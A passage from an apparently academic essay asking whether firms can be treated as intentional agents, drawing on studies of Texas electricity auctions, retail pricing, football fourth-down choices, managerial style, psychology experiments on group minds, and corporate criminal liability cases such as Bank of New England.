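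Most of these economists wanted to know whether firms maximise profit, and few were asking whether firms are agents. An agent can fail to maximise profit because it has false beliefs, wants other things too, or calculates badly, so a wrong prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it was mistaken. Correct predictions can also mislead. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms would probably not stay in business for long if they came nowhere near maximising their returns. If so, competition could leave behind firms that look like clever profit-seekers, whether or not they believe or want anything.

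The evidence is also limited. The research on Texas electricity firms covers an auction in which they sold only a small part of their power. The research on retail chains compares actual prices with an estimate of the best prices, and that estimate could be wrong. The football research covers only one kind of decision, which the head coach usually makes. The research on executives measures how company policies differ between managers, but not what anyone believes.

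### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Generating firms sold most of their power through contracts and planned their output a day ahead, but demand never matched the plans exactly, so the grid operator made up the difference through auctions. For each hour, a firm submitted a schedule of how much it would raise or cut its output at each price. The operator found the price at which the offers met demand, and every successful seller received that price.

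A seller that offers more electricity lowers the price it gets for all the electricity it sells. It should therefore ask for somewhat more than its costs, and how much more depends on what it expects its rivals to offer.

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had detailed data on firms' bids and generating costs, so they could work out which bids would have earned each firm the most. They studied early-evening auctions on weekdays between September 2001 and January 2003, and gave each firm a score:

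(profit from actual bids − profit from staying out) / (profit from best bids − profit from staying out).

A firm that bid perfectly would score 100 per cent, and a firm that gained nothing by bidding would score zero.

| Firm | Share of the state's generating capacity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TXU | 24% | 39% |
| Reliant | 18% | 79% |
| City of San Antonio | 8% | 23% |
| Central Power and Light | 7% | 8% |
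| Calpine | 5% | 37% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2% | 6% |
| City of Bryan | under 1% | 45% |

An analyst who assumed that Reliant wanted profit and understood the market would have predicted its bids quite well. The same assumptions would have failed for nearly all the other 34 firms, since none of them earned more than half of what it could have. Two would have done better to stay out of the auction. Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with more at stake bid better, but the pattern is only approximate, since TXU, the largest firm in the state, did worse than the small city utilities of Bryan and Brownsville.

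The firms had enough information to bid better. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule in which a firm assumes that its rivals will bid as they did three days earlier and chooses the best reply. Every firm had the data to follow this rule, which would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bids. Most firms instead asked so much for extra power that the operator bought it elsewhere.

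Hortaçsu and Puller think that setting up a skilled trading operation would cost a small firm more than it is worth. If they are right, a small firm that bids crudely may still be pursuing profit sensibly. The auctions also handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the state's power. Assuming the firms did everything else perfectly, they earned on average 80 per cent of the total profit available to them, so a low score in the auction is weak evidence about what a firm wants.

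The scores measure profit, and an unprofitable firm can still be predictable. Individual firms in Texas made much the same mistake in auction after auction. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) tried to predict these mistakes by dropping the assumption that firms' beliefs are accurate. They used a cognitive hierarchy, a model from experiments on how people play games. A level-0 firm offers just enough power to meet its contracts, whatever its rivals do. A level-1 firm believes that all its rivals are at level 0 and chooses its best reply. A level-2 firm believes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Every firm above level 0 therefore underestimates its rivals and expects them to offer little power, so it thinks it can charge more than it can.

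The main version of the model estimated each firm's probable level from its size alone. The smallest of the 12 firms had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1. The model's predictions accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in firms' actual profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which each firm made the best reply to its rivals' actual bids. Hortaçsu and colleagues then estimated the hierarchy again without the data from a two-month outage at a nuclear plant, and used it to predict profits during the outage, where it again did better than the best-reply model.

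This is some of the best evidence for the empirical premise. Ascribing false beliefs to these firms predicted their behaviour better than ascribing true ones, just as the analyst in the airline example needed the airline's own forecast rather than the true state of the market. But part of the improvement comes from level 0, which ascribes no beliefs about rivals. Someone who predicts that a firm will offer only what its contracts require relies on a fixed rule, and so takes the design stance.

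Hortaçsu and colleagues themselves call the hierarchy an "as-if" model of how these firms were managed. The larger firms they visited had trading floors, several employees with doctorates and specially written software. At the smaller ones, employees who mostly knew about running the plant had little time for the auction and did not seem to think about it in the model's terms. If nobody at a firm ever considered what its rivals would bid, it is odd to say that the firm had a false belief about it. An interpretivist could accept that oddity, but a functionalist might not, since habit may have been all that filled the belief's role at the smaller firms.

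How well these predictions work also depends on firms' experience. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite research by Doraszelski and colleagues on Britain's electricity market, which found that bidding fitted an equilibrium three to four years after deregulation. In an equilibrium, every firm makes the best reply to the others. Kasberger and Woodward do not think equilibrium analysis applies to auctions that are rare, newly opened or recently disrupted by a large shock. This is a problem for the argument from prediction, because the assumption of accurate beliefs works worst in unfamiliar situations, where successful predictions would be the strongest evidence that firms are intentional agents.

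### One price in every town

A grocery chain that wants as much profit as possible should charge more where shoppers care less about price. Economists measure how much shoppers care with elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If an item costs the chain *c*, and the elasticity in a town is a constant ε greater than 1, the most profitable price there is *c* × ε/(ε − 1). For a jar of coffee that costs the chain $2, the best price is $3 in a town where the elasticity is 3 and $4 in a town where it is 2. Anyone who ascribed to the chain a desire for as much profit as possible and accurate beliefs about both towns would predict that it charges a dollar more in the second.

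The prediction that a retail chain will set each store's prices to maximize profit is usually wrong. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow 2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and competitors vary widely from store to store. It estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year as a result. An analyst who wants to predict the price of coffee at one store would therefore learn more from the chain's price in the next town than from studying the local shoppers.

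But DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly consistent with each chain maximising profit. The ascriptions that fail for individual stores therefore work fairly well for whole chains. This gives some support to believers in corporate agency, who think the agent is the chain, not the store. The support is limited because the chain also decides whether its stores may set different prices, so the failures at store level are also failures to predict the chain.

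An analyst might explain uniform prices in several ways. The managers may never have got round to changing them, in which case the chain fails to act on its desire for profit. Or the chain may expect customers to resent paying more than people in the next town, a belief the analyst has left out. Uniform prices might also be the most profitable choice. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which found that national prices can earn a large chain more than local ones, depending on its competition. One possible reason is that a chain with a single national price cannot be drawn into local price wars. If the same were true of groceries, the chains' behaviour would confirm that they wanted profit, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow's benchmark would be wrong. But the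 result may not apply to groceries such as coffee, which sell very differently from cameras.

An analyst who ignored beliefs and desires and predicted that a retailer charges the same price in all its stores would do well, though not perfectly. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that the extent of uniform pricing varies across products, even within food categories, so the analyst would have to learn which products the rule covers.

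### Kicking on fourth down

Professional football teams are unusual firms, but their goals are easier to identify than those of most firms. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005) argues that a team's decisions during play affect its profit almost entirely through its chance of winning. Coaches also face the same choices repeatedly, can see what other teams do, and often lose their jobs. So if firms maximise anything, football teams should maximise their chance of winning.

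Romer studied what American football teams do on fourth down, when a team has one last play to advance the ball far enough to keep it. The team can try to advance it, or it can kick, either to try for three points or to give its opponents the ball in a worse position. Romer used more than 700 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points having the ball at each place on the field is worth on average. The analysis covers the first quarter of each game, before the score and the clock start to affect what teams should do.

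Suppose a team is two yards from its opponents' goal line. A kick is almost certain to score three points. Trying for a touchdown has about a three-sevenths chance of scoring seven, so the two choices are worth the same in immediate points. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start two yards from their own goal line, which is a bad position. Romer calculated that a team should try for the touchdown if it has more than about an 18 per cent chance of success, but teams in this position kicked all nine times.

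| | Teams kicked | Teams went for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking was better on average | 1,595 | 9 |
| Going for it was better on average | 959 | 109 |

Someone who assumed that the teams wanted to win and knew the odds would have predicted 1,704 of these 2,672 choices correctly (64 per cent), whereas someone who always predicted a kick would have been right 96 per cent of the time.

Estimates of the best choice are often uncertain. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) gives an example in which going for it appeared to give a team a chance of winning 1.1 percentage points higher than a kick at goal would. When the paper re-estimated the model many times on resampled data, 44 per cent of the new estimates favoured the kick. This is a reason to distrust such estimates when the decision is close, but it does little to excuse the teams two yards from the goal line, where the chance of a touchdown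 was more than twice what they needed.

The result is evidence against the claim that teams pursue victory with accurate beliefs about the odds. It is weaker evidence about whether a team is an agent, because a coach makes the choice. If the coach misjudges the odds, it is natural to attribute the false belief to the coach.

### Routines, targets and office politics

Economists and political scientists have also developed alternatives to ascribing goals and beliefs to a whole organisation. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. The firm sets targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit rather than maximising anything, and deals with conflicts between targets mostly by attending to one at a time. When it misses a target, its managers look for a remedy, starting close to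 the problem, and stop when they find one that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. The rest of the time, employees follow standard procedures.

Cyert and March tested this approach on one department of a large store. For ordinary goods, the department divided the cost of an item by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost $9 would come out at $15 and sell for $14.95. Cyert and March put rules like this into a computer program, and its output matched the store's real price to the penny for 188 of the 197 items they compared.

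This is prediction from the design stance, and an analyst is unlikely to do as well by thinking about what the store wanted. By Bennett's test, the store's pricing is like the thermostat. But the formula does not predict what the store will do if customers stop buying. On Cyert and March's theory, the store will then look for a remedy, and to predict which one it will choose, an analyst has to consider which target it has missed and what its managers think went wrong. That is much closer to the intentional stance. The agent has modest goals and limited information, but it acts on them. An analyst might therefore do best to switch from the design stance to the intentional stance when a firm runs into trouble.

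In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison used three methods to analyse the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His rational-actor model applies the intentional stance to a state by treating its government as one agent that chooses the best means to its ends. The model might explain the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba by supposing that the Soviet Union had too few long-range missiles and wanted to threaten the United States from nearby.

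The Soviet Union shipped the missiles to Cuba in secrecy, but built the launch sites without camouflage and in a layout that American analysts recognised from photographs. It is hard to see why a single agent that wanted secrecy would do both. Allison's organisational model explains the sites better. The units that built them followed the procedures they used at home, where they had not needed camouflage. Someone who knew those procedures could have predicted the mistake from the design stance.

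Allison's political model explains a government's decision as the result of bargaining among officials who see different problems and have different interests. He used it to explain how President Kennedy's advisers, some of whom wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, ended up with a naval blockade. The model applies the intentional stance to the officials rather than the government, as Moen recommends for groups.

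Allison already knew what had happened, so he could not show which model would have predicted it best. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, also objected that his rational-actor model was too simple, partly because it neglected how each side would allow for the other's response. The Texas auctions show how much allowing for a rival's response can matter. The models may also be good at explaining different things. The Soviet Union's aims help to explain why it sent missiles, and its routines why the Americans found them. Similarly, we might predict from an airline's aims that it will enter a new market, and from its usual procedures how long it will take and what it will get wrong.

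### Whether it helps to know the managers

Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, provide something close to a comparison between studying a company's record and studying its managers. They followed about 500 top managers who had worked for more than one large American firm. If a firm borrows more whenever a certain manager is there, and the manager's next firm also begins to borrow more, the manager is probably responsible. They estimated equations of this form:

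policy = firm's usual level + effect of the year + effect of the firm's current circumstances + manager's effect.

They estimated each equation first without the last term and then with it. Including the managers' identities increased the share of variation explained by a little over four percentage points on average. Managers mattered more for some policies, such as acquisitions and cost-cutting, than for others. Managers with MBAs tended to follow more aggressive strategies. Even so, a firm's history and circumstances would usually have helped an analyst more than the names of its executives.

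The true contribution of managers may be smaller still, because firms do not hire executives at random. A board that has decided to cut costs will look for a cost-cutter. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to a change of policy, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. The firms' policies changed no more after these departures than would be expected without them. They also found that the usual statistical test detected managers' "styles" even in data scrambled to assign managers to firms where they had never worked.

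This supports the idea that a company has aims that outlast its staff. When policy does change under a new chief executive, the company may have already chosen that change. A sceptic can answer that the choice was really made by the directors, whose beliefs these studies did not measure. Some evidence from Texas also suggests that staff matter. When Hortaçsu and colleagues took account of whether a firm's power traders had studied economics, business or finance, the estimated effect of the firm's size fell from 14.6 to 3.1. Large firms may therefore have bid better partly because of whom they hired. However, the sample was only 12 firms, and the researchers had to guess from online profiles who had been in charge.

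A manager's degree or past policies are poor substitutes for knowing what the manager is thinking. Fabian Corver argues in *Explaining collective agency* (2025) that an interpreter needs this kind of knowledge. Corver accepts interpretivism about organised groups, but rejects the common view that an interpreter can ignore what happens inside a group, as people ignore each other's brain processes. Corver holds that the main evidence for a group's attitudes should be the intentional states of the members who take part in its internal processes.

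Suppose the airline keeps its fare at £100 after its rival's price cut. It may expect its passengers to stay, be about to close the route, or be negotiating to sell its landing slots to the rival. An outsider cannot tell which from the fare, but the people who made the decision know. Corver treats the members' attitudes as evidence of what the group believes and wants, whereas Moen concludes that they should replace the group's attitudes.

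Corver's advice is sensible when a company has just adopted a plan and done little to carry it out, but it is less convincing as a general rule. A company's managers may sincerely believe that it puts safety first, even though for 20 years it has cut its safety budget whenever profits fell. An analyst who wants to predict what it will do in the next bad year should rely on that record. Interpretivists have a particular reason to agree, because they hold that predictive success makes an ascription true. They have to reject the members' testimony about what the company believes if everything the company does points to a different belief. It would be safer to say that members' attitudes are one important source of evidence, and that their weight should depend on how well they predict what the company does.

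Questioning a firm's members might also miss some of the firm's attitudes. Most philosophers analyse a group's attitudes in terms of its members' attitudes, but Epstein (2022) argues in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states* that other facts help determine the group's attitudes. For example, an airline may keep using a demand forecast built into its pricing software long after the person who wrote it has left. If that forecast is part of what the airline believes, an interpreter could interview every employee without discovering it.

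*AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes the opposite view of what goes on inside a company. It accepts that nobody could easily predict Microsoft's more complicated behaviour from any one employee's mental states, but it holds that Microsoft is like a marionette in each action it performs, and that its beliefs and desires are a useful fiction. The comparison suits a single action, such as signing a contract, where an observer can usually find the person responsible. It suits a long course of action less well, because a puppeteer knows what the puppet will do next, while there may be nobody at a large company who knows this about the company as a whole.

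### Goals fitted after the event

If we invent a new desire for every surprising action, we can explain anything a firm does, but only after it has done it. Suppose we say that a firm places a value of 1 on whatever it does and 0 on everything else. The firm has then always chosen the action it values most, but this does not help us predict its next decision, because we do not know which action has a value of 1 until the firm has acted.

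Serious analysts would not do this deliberately, but they face a milder version of the problem because beliefs and desires can make up for each other. Suppose again that the airline keeps its fare at £100. Let *L* be the number of passengers it expects to lose each day, and let *V* be the value in pounds a day that it places on not being seen to follow its rival. It would earn £30,000 a day by matching the rival's fare, so it will prefer to keep its own if

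50 × (1,000 − *L*) + *V* > 30,000.

An airline that expects to lose 300 passengers and cares only about profit satisfies this condition, and so does one that expects to lose 500 and would pay £6,000 a day to protect its pride. An analyst cannot tell the two airlines apart from the decision alone. An analyst who can adjust both the expected passenger loss and the value of pride afterwards can fit any decision the airline makes.

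The two explanations do predict different behaviour in other situations. If the airline could quietly email its customers a £20 discount, the proud airline would do so to keep its passengers without publicly giving way. The airline that cares only about profit would not, since it already expects to earn £35,000 a day at the old fare. An analyst who picks one explanation now and writes down what the airline will do about the discount takes a real risk of being wrong.

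Romer faced the same problem with the football teams. They might want to win but misjudge the odds. Alternatively, coaches, owners or fans might dislike a fall in the chance of winning much more than they enjoy an equal rise, in which case kicking could be the right choice for them. This would explain some of the choices only if they gave falls about three times as much weight as rises. Romer could not tell from the existing data which explanation was right, but pointed out in 2005 that the two led to different predictions. Teams pursuing an unusual goal would go on kicking, whereas teams making a mistake would gradually kick less as data improved and computers got faster.

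Later evidence favours the view that the teams were mistaken. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which includes data from the 2014 to 2022 seasons, found that teams had become more willing to take risks on fourth down. But it assumed that the coaches' decisions were optimal and inferred the attitude to risk that best explained them, so the change in behaviour appears as a change in what coaches want. It also found that coaches tolerate more risk in their opponents' half of the field than in their own. Both findings may be true, but ascribing a different attitude to risk for each year and each part of the field can explain almost any decisions. Romer's prediction is stronger evidence because the teams could have proved it wrong.

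Researchers can get some of the same protection by holding data back, as Hortaçsu and colleagues did with the nuclear outage. They also used only one characteristic, size, to determine a firm's level, which left them less freedom to adjust the model. But they knew about the outage when they built the model and could have chosen a different one if it had failed, which researchers can't do when they forecast something that hasn't happened yet.

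### Which firms the premise fits

The premise is most secure for a firm like Reliant, which had a lot of money at stake, made the same kind of decision every day, soon learned the results and could afford specialists. If a firm meets these conditions, an analyst can usually assume that it wants profit and understands its situation. The conditions do not guarantee accurate predictions, since the coaches of Romer's teams had high stakes and plenty of practice and still kicked too often.

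For firms that know less, the analyst can do better by ascribing false beliefs, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. This works only while the mistakes follow a pattern that a rule would miss. The smallest Texas firms and the store's pricing department had habits that an analyst could learn directly, and it is doubtful that ascribing beliefs and desires to them improved the predictions. Some other behaviour is predictable because the law requires it. In these cases the premise is false if "reliably" means better than the alternatives, even though an analyst who used the intentional stance might often be right.

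A large firm can fall on both sides of this line. A retail chain may set its general price level much as a profit-seeker would, then apply those prices in every town without further thought. Whether a firm is predictable from the intentional stance can therefore depend on which of its decisions one has in mind.

The evidence is weakest on whether prediction works across many kinds of behaviour, since each of these studies looks at only one or a few. Nobody in the Texas research used the aims inferred from Reliant's bids to predict which power plants it would build, which rivals it would buy or what it would ask of its regulator. If those predictions had also succeeded, the case for treating Reliant as an agent would be much stronger than it is with only a score of 79 per cent in one auction.

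## How people and courts ascribe attitudes to companies

Few people who say that Apple wants its customers to buy new phones have checked how well such statements predict what Apple does. Psychologists have studied when people talk like this and what they seem to mean by it. Judges and juries also ascribe attitudes to companies, often to decide whether to punish them. Both the everyday and the legal practice bear on the argument from prediction. If people would ascribe beliefs to companies whether or not it helped them predict anything, the habit is poor evidence that it does help. And if companies change their behaviour because people ascribe beliefs to them, the ascriptions may cause some of the predictive success that the argument relies on.

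### How people explain what groups do

According to Malle's *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (2010), people look for five things when they judge whether someone acted intentionally: a desire for some outcome, a belief that the action will bring it about, an intention to act, the skill to do it, and awareness of doing it. They usually explain an intentional action by giving the agent's reasons, as in "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had fixed her car". Sometimes they give the background to those reasons instead, as in "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy", which doesn't imply that Kim considered her laziness when deciding. Only a reason explanation describes how things looked to the agent, so the share of reason explanations people give for a group's actions roughly measures how far they treat the group as an agent.

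Matthew O'Laughlin and Malle used this measure in three experiments published in 2002. They asked people to explain, as if to a friend, why an individual or a group had done something, such as why Nina used drugs or why the high school seniors did. Some groups were aggregates, whose members act separately, and others acted jointly, like a committee making a decision.

| Share of explanations that gave reasons | Individuals | Jointly acting groups | Aggregates |
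|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | not included | 56% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 81% | 62% |
| Follow-up | 66% | 86% | 46% |

People gave reasons for joint actions even more often than for the actions of individuals. Malle suggests that people may see jointly acting groups as "hyperagents", more deliberate and determined than any one person, because such a group has to talk things through and overcome its members' disagreements before it can act. Propagandists can exploit this by describing their enemies as highly organised.

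These percentages do not measure how accurate the ascriptions are. Most of the Texas electricity firms were hard to predict by assuming that they wanted profit and understood the market, so people's readiness to ascribe reasons to groups probably doesn't come from a record of good predictions. That readiness may even cause mistakes. The Soviet missile sites in Cuba were left uncamouflaged only because of routine, but someone who saw the Soviet government as a hyperagent might have looked for a cunning purpose.

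### When a group and its members differ

When people say "the company wants", they might still mean only that its members do. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, using eight short stories and 116 students and faculty at Yale. In four of the stories, every member of a group had an attitude that the group itself seemed to lack. In one, the members of an organisation against the death penalty discover that they are all interested in American history before the Civil War, and set up a separate history society with exactly the same members. It is odd to say that the history society wants to fight the death penalty, even though all its members do.

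In the other four stories, the group seemed to have an attitude that none of its members had. In one, a community association was choosing music for an event. Some members wanted punk and couldn't stand classical, others wanted classical and disliked punk, and the association settled on classic rock.

Some participants rated whether the group had the attitude, others whether any member had it, and the rest whether each member had it. For the first four groups, participants ascribed attitudes to the members but not to the group. For the other four, they agreed that the group had the attitude but not that any of its members did. In the stories about those last four groups, which of the three questions participants answered accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in their ratings.

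This is evidence against Quinton's view that such sentences are shorthand for claims about most of the members. It is weaker evidence that people were attributing to the group a desire or belief like a person's. "The association prefers classic rock" may mean only that it chose classic rock. In another story, an organisation "knows" how to build a space shuttle although no member does, but this may mean only that the members can build one together.

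Jenkins and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they read about the attitudes of individuals and groups, and while they predicted what individuals and groups would do. The regions usually active when people think about other minds showed no difference in activity between individuals and groups. We would expect this result if people reason about companies much as they reason about each other, but also if the participants had been thinking about the groups' members.

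People may find it hard to think about a group's mind and its members' minds at the same time. Adam Waytz and Liane Young found in 2012 that the more of a mind people ascribed to a group, the less of one they ascribed to its members. This tendency would put an analyst at a disadvantage, since predicting a company well can require attention both to its aims and to the people who run it.

### Thinking and feeling

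Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about a company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). In the average ratings, which Sytsma and Machery reproduce, "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" scored 6.6, as did a sentence about what Acme believed. Sentences about what it wanted, knew and had decided scored 6.3, 6.1 and 5.2. Five sentences about experiences, such as vividly imagining a purple square, scored between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are unwilling to ascribe to groups any state that requires consciousness. Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found the same contrast in Hong Kong, though the difference between groups and individuals was smaller than among Americans.

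Later researchers could not reproduce one of the most striking results, Knobe and Prinz's finding that people accepted "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" but not "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". Besides the word "feeling", these sentences differ in that only the first includes what Acme is upset about. When Sytsma and Machery compared being upset with feeling upset, people rated both near the middle of the scale. Malle reports that Adam Arico also found that the word "feeling" made no difference. Arico's participants rated ascriptions of mental states to groups at 4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for individuals.

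The remaining difference may have little to do with consciousness. Sytsma and Machery found that people were very reluctant to say that a group was napping, had insomnia or had been murdered. None of these is mainly a matter of feeling, but each requires a body. Saying that a company feels a sudden urge or a pain may sound odd for the same reason. People may also be less used to reading about companies' feelings, although Malle quickly found headlines that called Microsoft angry or happy.

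Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier defended a version of the original contrast in *Corporations Are Cyborgs* (2015). They found that people saw companies as able to think but not to feel, and that companies could provoke anger as wrongdoers but attracted little sympathy as victims. The dispute about feelings matters little to the argument from prediction, which depends only on beliefs, desires and intentions, and people in these experiments readily ascribed those to companies.

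### What people mean and whether it is true

Velasquez holds that people speak metaphorically when they ascribe intentions to a company. Malle objects that this is a claim about what people mean, and that Velasquez gives no evidence for it. In a pilot study by Arico and colleagues, people gave "Some corporations want lower taxes" an average of 6.1 on a scale from 1 (figuratively true) to 7 (literally true). A pilot study is thin evidence, but it favours Malle. It is also a problem for Danley, who accused French of changing the meaning of "intend" to make it cover companies, because ordinary speakers already seem to use such words of companies.

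Malle goes further, and suggests that a scholar who says most people are wrong about group intentions must be confused about the concept of intention. But people can agree on what a word means and still misapply it. Someone who thinks a storm intends to punish a village uses "intends" in its usual sense, but is wrong about the storm. We can learn from experiments on ascription what people believe about companies, but we have to study companies to find out whether those beliefs are true.

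Philosophers generally think that we can trust only moral agents. If an alarm clock we rely on doesn't ring, it hasn't betrayed us, whereas a friend who promised to wake us and didn't might have. In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, Tallant and Pouryousefi (2026) argue that people speak, behave and theorise as if they trust corporations, that this amounts to taking a realist view of corporate moral agency, and that our behaviour and theories can justify such a view. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of an earlier article, they also argue that people's anger at institutions, and the responsibility they assign to them, imply that they trust the institutions as distinct from the individuals in them.

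Whatever trust requires, this argument needs support beyond how people treat companies. If people can trust something merely by taking it to be a moral agent, they may really trust companies and still be mistaken about them, as a child can trust an imaginary friend. If people can trust only actual moral agents, we need to know whether companies are moral agents before we can tell whether people trust them or only rely on them and get angry when they fail.

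Defenders of the argument from trust could add that trusting companies works. Passengers who trust an airline to maintain its aircraft nearly always arrive safely, though most of them know nothing about its mechanics. This would be a reason to think the airline was a moral agent if nobody could explain it otherwise, but conscientious mechanics and strict inspectors might explain it just as well. This defence would also turn the argument from trust into another argument from success, which would have to establish moral agency as well as agency.

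### What the Bank of New England knew

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, so courts have to decide whether a company had one even though philosophers disagree about corporate minds. American courts mostly rely on *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a doctrine that makes a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and treats their knowledge and intentions as the company's own. Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, traces its use against American companies to civil cases around the time of the Civil War. Judges defended it as convenient and good for the public, without claiming to have discovered anything about the nature of companies.

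The doctrine can ascribe attitudes to a company that are useless for predicting what it will do. In a 1998 case, a lobbyist for Sun-Diamond Growers had defrauded the company to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The court held the company responsible because he might also have meant to help it, although the court thought the company looked more like a victim. Assuming that Sun-Diamond wanted to be defrauded would not help an analyst predict its next decision.

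A minority of courts supplement this with the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds up what different employees know. The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch. Each time, he gave a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the money in one lump sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

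The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about the reporting requirement if any employee had learned of it on the job, or if several employees each knew part of it and the parts added up to the whole. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, while McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, went free. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff, and that they should not escape liability just because no single employee had combined that knowledge.

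Philosophers and lawyers often use the case as an example of a company that knew something none of its employees knew. Tollefsen describes three tellers who each cashed a cheque, and a supervisor who knew the rule but not the transactions, and Diamantis tells a similar story. But according to the court's opinion, one teller handled each withdrawal, and both head tellers knew how McDonough withdrew his money and what the bank had to report. Another former teller testified that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The head tellers' acquittals don't prove that they were ignorant, since jurors may only have thought the prosecution hadn't proved its case against them. So the court may not have needed the collective knowledge doctrine it approved.

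Suppose the popular version of the doctrine were true. One bank employee knows that a customer has withdrawn $12,000, another knows that the bank must report such withdrawals, and they never speak to each other. On Tollefsen's interpretation, the doctrine ascribes both pieces of knowledge to the bank, along with the conclusion that it has to report this withdrawal. An analyst who took this literally, and thought that the bank wanted to obey the law, would predict that it will file a report. It won't, because nobody has connected the two facts, so the analyst would predict better by treating the bank as ignorant. Tollefsen quotes a similar remark from the commission on the September 11 attacks, that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew".

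By the predictive standard, a company does not know something merely because different employees each know part of it. The doctrine that treats the company as knowing it may still be good law, because it gives companies a reason to bring the parts together, whether or not the ascription is true.

Diamantis also points out that the doctrine works only for knowledge. Whatever people know is true, so one employee's knowledge can't conflict with another's, and a court can add it all up. Beliefs can be false, and a company that held every belief of every employee would constantly contradict itself. The doctrine has no way to choose among conflicting beliefs, as List and Pettit's procedures do among members' conflicting judgements. Intentions are also hard to add up. If two tellers each intend to pay the same customer $5,500, it is unclear whether the bank intends to pay out $11,000 or only to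 pay out $5,500 twice. This supports the judges in the tobacco case, who accepted that a company's knowledge could accumulate but doubted that its intent could.

Jurors could use a different method to decide whether the Bank of New England had acted wilfully. The trial judge allowed them to convict if they found "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law, and told them to consider how the bank had informed its staff, checked on them and responded to warnings. This method is closer to an analyst's because it treats the bank's overall conduct as evidence of its attitude.

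### Asking jurors what a company intended

Diamantis wants juries to use a method of this kind for every state of mind. Jurors cannot observe a human defendant's intentions, so they infer them from what the defendant did and the circumstances. Diamantis thinks they should do the same for companies. The prosecution and the defence would each tell a story in which the company was a single character, and the jurors would decide which story was more plausible.

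One of Diamantis's examples is an English ferry company whose ship sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The company escaped conviction for manslaughter because no individual had been negligent enough. Jurors who looked at the company as a whole, including its record of carelessness, might well have inferred that it was grossly negligent.

The proposal rests partly on how people ascribe mental states. Diamantis sees no reason to make jurors judge companies in a special way if people judge companies and individuals by the same mental processes, and if one purpose of criminal law is to express public condemnation. But Diamantis regards corporate mental states as a legal fiction worth keeping because it is useful, and does not conclude that companies have minds. Tallant and Pouryousefi draw a realist conclusion from similar habits of ascription. Diamantis's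 caution seems wiser, because the social benefits of condemning a company can justify a rule for trials but are not evidence of what the company is like.

Jurors would also bring their usual biases. If people see groups as hyperagents, a jury may infer a plan when the company had none. Jurors know how events turned out, so skilled lawyers can fit different aims to the same decision, just as either pride or optimism could explain why the airline kept its fare at £100. A judge could reduce this risk by asking whether the alleged intention also explains other things the company did at the time.

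### How ascriptions change companies

People who ascribe attitudes usually seem to be trying to detect something that is already there. In *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, Tollefsen applies to institutions the philosopher Victoria McGeer's view that ascriptions also regulate behaviour. If someone tells a friend that they intend to start going to the gym, the friend will expect to see them there, and they will have some explaining to do if they stay at home. This makes them more likely to go, and so easier to predict. Tollefsen thinks that much the same happens to a bank when a court ascribes knowledge to it:

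1. The court holds that the bank knew it had to report certain transactions, and punishes it for not doing so.
2. To avoid being punished again, the bank trains its staff and installs software that tracks each customer's transactions.
3. Information that used to stay with one teller now reaches somebody who has to act on it.
4. Outsiders who predict that the bank will report large withdrawals because it knows about them are right more often.
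5. Their success encourages them to go on treating the bank as something that knows things, and to hold it to what it knows.

Companies also ascribe attitudes to themselves. In 1999 Philip Morris began a campaign to present itself to its employees and the public as a responsible company "working to make a difference". Tollefsen argues that such a story creates expectations about what the company will do next, and that departments may adopt its goals in their own plans. She also thinks that critics' stories led Philip Morris to change its own.

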